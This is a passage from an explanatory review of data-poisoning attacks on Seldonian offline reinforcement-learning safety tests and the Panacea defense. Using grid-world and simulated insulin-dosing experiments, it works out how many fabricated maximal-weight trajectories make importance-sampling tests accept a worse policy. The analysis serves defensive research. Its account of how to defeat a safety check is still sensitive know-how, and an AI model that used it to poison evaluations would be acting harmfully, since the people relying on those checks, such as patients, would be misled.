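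Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for learning a policy from a fixed dataset. To illustrate their argument, suppose that 5% of the records concern treatment A and all show success, while the rest concern treatment B and half show success. A may always work, or it may always fail and an attacker who could alter 5% of the records may have changed every one of A's. A learner that finds the best policy whenever the data are clean must choose A. If A always fails, the learner loses half the range of returns compared with choosing B.

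A Seldonian algorithm can avoid this problem because it only has to do no worse than πb, so it can keep πb when the evidence for a change is weak. With k set for 5% corruption and α = 0.1, Panacea would cut the weight of A's records from 20 to about 2. The estimate for always choosing A would then be about 0.1, and the test would reject that policy, even if A really did always work.

Learners that can keep collecting data have more ways to handle corruption. In *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021) run several algorithms side by side, each built for a different guess about the total corruption C, and use the observed rewards to choose among them. In problems with a finite number of states, the total loss over T episodes is of order √T + C, even when C is not known in advance. A safety test cannot use this method because it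 must judge a policy before anyone tries it.

### Other guarantees under bounded corruption

Most other methods for fixed datasets search for a nearly optimal policy instead of testing one candidate against πb. Zhang and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features and that an attacker can replace a known share q of the individual steps. Their algorithm combines robust regression with a penalty for actions with little data, and the penalty grows with q. If the data cover every relevant situation well, the algorithm does not need q as an input.

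They also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of d·H·q, where H is the number of steps. The attacker concentrates on the state and action that the data cover least, so corrupting a small share of the whole dataset can corrupt a large share of the data for that pair. Large importance weights create the same weakness in an IS test, because a rare action can dominate the estimate.

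Later methods relax some of these assumptions but still restrict the corruption or the environment:

- Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, drop the linear model. They require the total amount of corruption to be known and the data to cover one good policy. Corruption then adds an error proportional to its total amount divided by the number of episodes.
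- Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, let the attacker alter a share q of whole trajectories. They allow more features than trajectories, provided that only a few features matter. The loss from corruption grows with √q.
- *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) covers several agents that learn from people's preferences. The loss again grows with √q when the data do not cover every situation.

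The square root weakens these results when the corrupted share is small, since √0.03 is about 0.17. The results also leave out constants and measure the distance from an unknown optimal policy, so a hospital could not use them to calculate how far a particular policy might fall short. Panacea's IS formula is cruder but produces a specific number.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) do calculate such numbers in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They train policies with differential privacy, which adds random noise during learning so that no small set of records can change the outcome much. Their guarantee covers up to r additions, deletions or alterations, so here too the user has to set a limit on the corruption. In the Atari game Freeway, they guaranteed at least half the original performance with 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned,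 compared with 0.008% for an earlier method, COPA. In Breakout the figures were 2.05% and 0.0075%.

The noise reduces performance even when the data are clean. With one learning algorithm, the average score at the highest noise level fell from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385 to 268 in Breakout. The guarantee compares a policy with one trained the same way on clean data, not with πb, so a policy could keep half of that clean-data performance and still be much worse than the one it replaces. To calculate the guarantee, Liu and colleagues played each game 500 times with the trained policies. This is harmless in a game, but for insulin dosing it would mean trying the new policy on patients, or trusting a simulator, before knowing whether it is safe.

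## What the grid-world and diabetes experiments show

Ozisik and Thomas tested the attack and Panacea on two simulated tasks. For each task they chose a policy πe that was worse than πb, added fabricated records to genuine data from πb, and counted how many it took before the safety test accepted πe.

### The two tasks

The first task is a grid-world of nine squares, where a bad policy does no harm. An agent starts in the top-left corner and earns a reward of 1, discounted by the time taken, when it reaches the bottom-right corner.

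The second is insulin dosing for one simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. Before each meal, a bolus calculator works out how much insulin to inject from two settings, CR and CF. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example* page on diabetes treatment gives the formula:

dose = carbohydrates / CR + (blood glucose − target) / CF.

For example, with CR = 10 and CF = 20, a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrates and a blood glucose reading 60 mg/dL above target calls for 6 + 3 = 9 units of insulin. The best settings differ from person to person. Too much insulin can cause confusion, coma or death.

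A policy in this task is a pair of triangular probability distributions, one for CR (between 5 and 50) and one for CF (between 1 and 31). Policies differ only in where the triangles peak. Each episode consists of a single draw of CR and CF, so the importance weight is one ratio rather than a product over many steps. The attacker finds the CR and CF pair with the largest weight and records it k times, each with a perfect return of 1.

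Ozisik and Thomas ran each policy 10,000 times to estimate its value. In the grid-world, J(πb) was about 0.797 and J(πe) about 0.728. In the diabetes task, they were 0.218 and 0.145. Each safety test started from 1,500 genuine trajectories, and k went up to 150. The plots show the lower bound averaged over 750 trials, and a test "fails" at the k where this average reaches J(πb). Ozisik and Thomas don't plot the pass rates but report them as around 0% before that point and 100% after it.

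### Why one test failed at 1 record and the other at 49

In both tasks, without Panacea, the WIS test failed after one fabricated trajectory and the IS test failed after 49, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset.

The WIS result is easy to reproduce. The calculations in this section are not in the paper and assume δ = 0.05. Suppose the genuine weights sum to their expected total of 1,500 and the genuine data estimate J(πe) correctly. One fabricated record with a return of 1 then needs a weight of 209 to get the bad policy accepted in the diabetes task, and 880 in the grid-world. Judging from the scale of the plots, the largest possible weights were far higher, at roughly 2,000 in the diabetes task and more than 10³⁰ in the grid-world.

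It may seem odd that two such different tasks gave exactly the same count for IS. The fabricated records add i*·k/(n + k) to the estimate, and the test subtracts a margin of i*·√(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)). Both terms are proportional to i*, the largest possible weight. When i* is large they swamp the genuine data, and the test fails once the first term exceeds the second:

k > √((n + k)·ln(1/δ)/2).

With n = 1,500 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 48.15 at k = 48 and 48.17 at k = 49, so the test fails at 49. Neither the environment nor the quality of πe appears in the formula. For the values of J in these experiments, any i* above about 170 gives the same answer. The paper's experimental section does not state δ, but 49 is consistent with δ = 0.05, whereas δ = 0.01 would give 60.

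The higher count does not make IS more robust, because its lower bound on genuine data was already tens of units below zero in the diabetes task and about −10²⁹ in the grid-world. The first 48 fabricated records only offset a margin that no policy could have overcome.

More data would not help much either, because the number of fabricated trajectories needed grows only with the square root of the number of genuine ones. With 150,000 genuine trajectories, 475 fabricated ones would be enough, which is 0.3% of the data instead of 3.2%.

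### What Panacea changed

Ozisik and Thomas then repeated the attack with Panacea capping the weights. The table gives the number of fabricated trajectories at which each test failed. "None" means the test did not fail with up to 150.

| Test | α | Diabetes | Grid-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS without Panacea | – | 49 | 49 |
| IS with Panacea | 5 | 49 | 50 |
| | 1 | 53 | 55 |
| | 0.5 | 59 | 68 |
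| | 0.1 | none | none |
| WIS without Panacea | – | 1 | 1 |
| WIS with Panacea | 1 | 1 | none |
| | 0.5 | 65 | none |
| | 0.01 | 65 | none |

For IS, the gains at α = 0.5 and above are small. The cap c replaces i* in both the fabricated contribution and the margin, so the fabricated records still add less than the margin subtracts until k reaches 49. After that, a lower cap reduces their net contribution. In the grid-world with α = 0.5 and k = 68, the cap is about 11.3. The fabricated records add 0.49 to the estimate and the margin subtracts 0.35, for a net gain of 0.14. The genuine records supply the rest of the 0.797 that πe needs to pass.

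Ozisik and Thomas's conference poster, *Security Analysis of Safe & Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, swaps the paper's two results for α = 0.5, giving 59 for the grid-world and 68 for diabetes. The poster most likely has the labels the wrong way round, because Ozisik's dissertation agrees with the paper and 59 fabricated records would be too few to make the grid-world test fail. At k = 59, the fabricated records would have a net effect of 0.089. The genuine ones could contribute at most 0.728 × 1,500/1,559, or 0.700, on average, because capping never raises a weighted return. The total of 0.789 is short of the 0.797 needed, and the test could not fail before about k = 61.

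At α = 0.1 the IS test never accepted the bad policy, and the same calculation suggests that it would not have done so for any k. The average bound could reach at most about 0.20 in the diabetes task and 0.73 in the grid-world, both below J(πb). The α-security guarantee does not explain this result. The experiments used the ordinary threshold, J(πb), at which α = 0.1 rules out only policies more than 0.1 worse than πb, and the bad policies were only 0.073 and 0.069 worse. The test rejected them because the margin canceled part of what the fabricated records added.

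The improvement for WIS, from 1 record to 65, looks much more impressive. But at α = 0.01 and 0.5 the published cap is so low that the test just averages the returns and ignores πe. In the diabetes task, such a test fails when

k(1 − 0.218)/(n + k) ≥ √(ln(1/δ)/2(n + k)),

which first happens at k = 62. The reported figure is 65. An average genuine return of 0.2165 instead of 0.218 would account for the difference, and an error of that size could easily come from estimating J(πb) with a finite number of runs.

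The same formula gives 253 for the grid-world, where πb's average return is already high, so each perfect return raises it less. The plots stop at 150 fabricated records, so "none" there means only that the test withstood up to that many.

At α = 1 the cap is looser. With one fabricated record, it is about 95,000 times the smallest possible weight, so the attacker in the diabetes task has enough influence to succeed immediately. In the grid-world, the smallest weight is presumably so small that even this cap reduces nearly all the weights to the same value.

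The diabetes result at α = 0.01 also shows the gap in the WIS proof. A plain average of πb's returns has a lower bound of about 0.186 on genuine data. That bound had to rise to 0.218 for the test to fail at k = 65, an increase of about 0.03, although the user had asked for an increase of no more than 0.01.

### How realistic the worst case is

A NeurIPS reviewer asked how much worse the attack is than data problems that occur in practice. The experiments do not show this, because every added record was the most damaging one possible.

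For IS, the number of bad records needed to make the test fail depends heavily on how extreme the errors are. If each bad record contributed half the maximum weighted return, the uncapped test would fail at 98 records instead of 49. At a tenth of the maximum, it would fail at 555, or 27% of the data. Ordinary mistakes would rarely come close to the maximum, because a record needs both a very large weight and a high return to get there.

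The finding that WIS is fragile survives the reviewer's objection better than the count of 49 for IS. The weight of 209 that defeats WIS in the diabetes task is only about a tenth of the maximum, and the 880 needed in the grid-world is a negligible fraction of the maximum there. A single accidental record could plausibly defeat WIS if it paired an action that πb rarely takes with the return from another episode.

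Ozisik and Thomas suggest that a misconfigured insulin pump could produce 49 trajectories in a morning. That seems too fast for a single pump. In the Seldonian Toolkit's version of the task, one episode is a full day, so 49 episodes would be seven weeks of one patient's treatment. A morning is more plausible if the dataset pools many patients whose pumps have the same fault.

Accidental errors can also be systematic. Lobo and colleagues chose steps at random but shifted each in the most damaging direction. In the cancer and HIV tasks, this did nearly as much damage as targeting the most influential steps. A miscalibrated sensor that shifts every reading the same way might therefore do more harm than random noise, if that direction favors the new policy.

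Practitioners may already have some protection. Lobo and colleagues followed the standard practice of treating any estimated probability under πb below 0.01 as 0.01, which stops a single step from multiplying the weight by more than 100. But ten such steps can still produce a weight of 10²⁰, and they note that an attacker can exploit this repeated multiplication. Ozisik and Thomas compared Panacea only with tests that had no cap, so their results do not show whether it outperforms a common-sense fixed cap.

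### What the trials did not measure

Panacea was given the exact number of fabricated trajectories as an input in every trial, and the experiments did not test estimates that were too low or too high.

A more serious omission is that no trial shows how often Panacea accepts a policy that is better than πb. Both evaluation policies were worse than πb, so a test that rejected every policy would have had a perfect score. Another reviewer of Ozisik and Thomas's paper asked whether the cap's dependence on α and k would prevent the method from being useful in practice, and the published results do not resolve that question.

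A rough calculation suggests that the margin would make it considerably harder for better policies to pass. With the earlier IS settings of α = 0.1 and k = 49, the margin is 0.097, so a better diabetes policy would need a capped estimate of 0.315 to pass, which is 44% above πb's value. A better grid-world policy would need 0.894, compared with 0.797 for πb.

The Seldonian Toolkit's diabetes example could serve as a model for the missing measurement. It uses a different virtual patient, uncorrupted data and a variant of importance sampling designed for policies that cover different ranges of actions. It runs 100 trials at each of ten dataset sizes and records how often the algorithm returns a new policy. The algorithm began returning new policies with about 15 days of data but needed about 1,000 days to return one in every trial. It never returned a policy that violated the safety constraint,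 whereas a version without the constraint sometimes did, with as many as 100 days of data. Repeating this experiment with Panacea at several values of k would show how many more days of data its protection requires.

The evidence is also narrow, since Ozisik and Thomas used one pair of policies per task, one patient and one dataset size. They released their code under the same title as the poster, with one command to reproduce the published results and another to run the experiments with random policies, but the code page still lists part of the random-policy version as unfinished. Ozisik's dissertation reports the same experiments with no new runs, and no one else appears to have published a replication or used the code in later work.

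The diabetes results also depend on the simulator. Ozisik and Thomas used a Python implementation of a simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. According to the Seldonian Toolkit page, which uses the same software, this implementation is an imperfect approximation of the approved version. For many of its thirty virtual patients, blood glucose reached physically impossible levels within hours under every reasonable pair of settings.

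Even a test that worked perfectly would check only the reward it was given. In the 2020 experiment, the reward penalized any departure from ideal blood glucose, so a policy could pass by reducing high readings even if it made dangerous lows more common. The Seldonian Toolkit's example avoids this by placing its safety constraint on low blood glucose alone. At the meta-reviewer's suggestion, Ozisik and Thomas warned casual readers in the published version of their paper that a mathematical guarantee does not replace a field's own safety requirements. They added that diabetes treatment would still need medical oversight.
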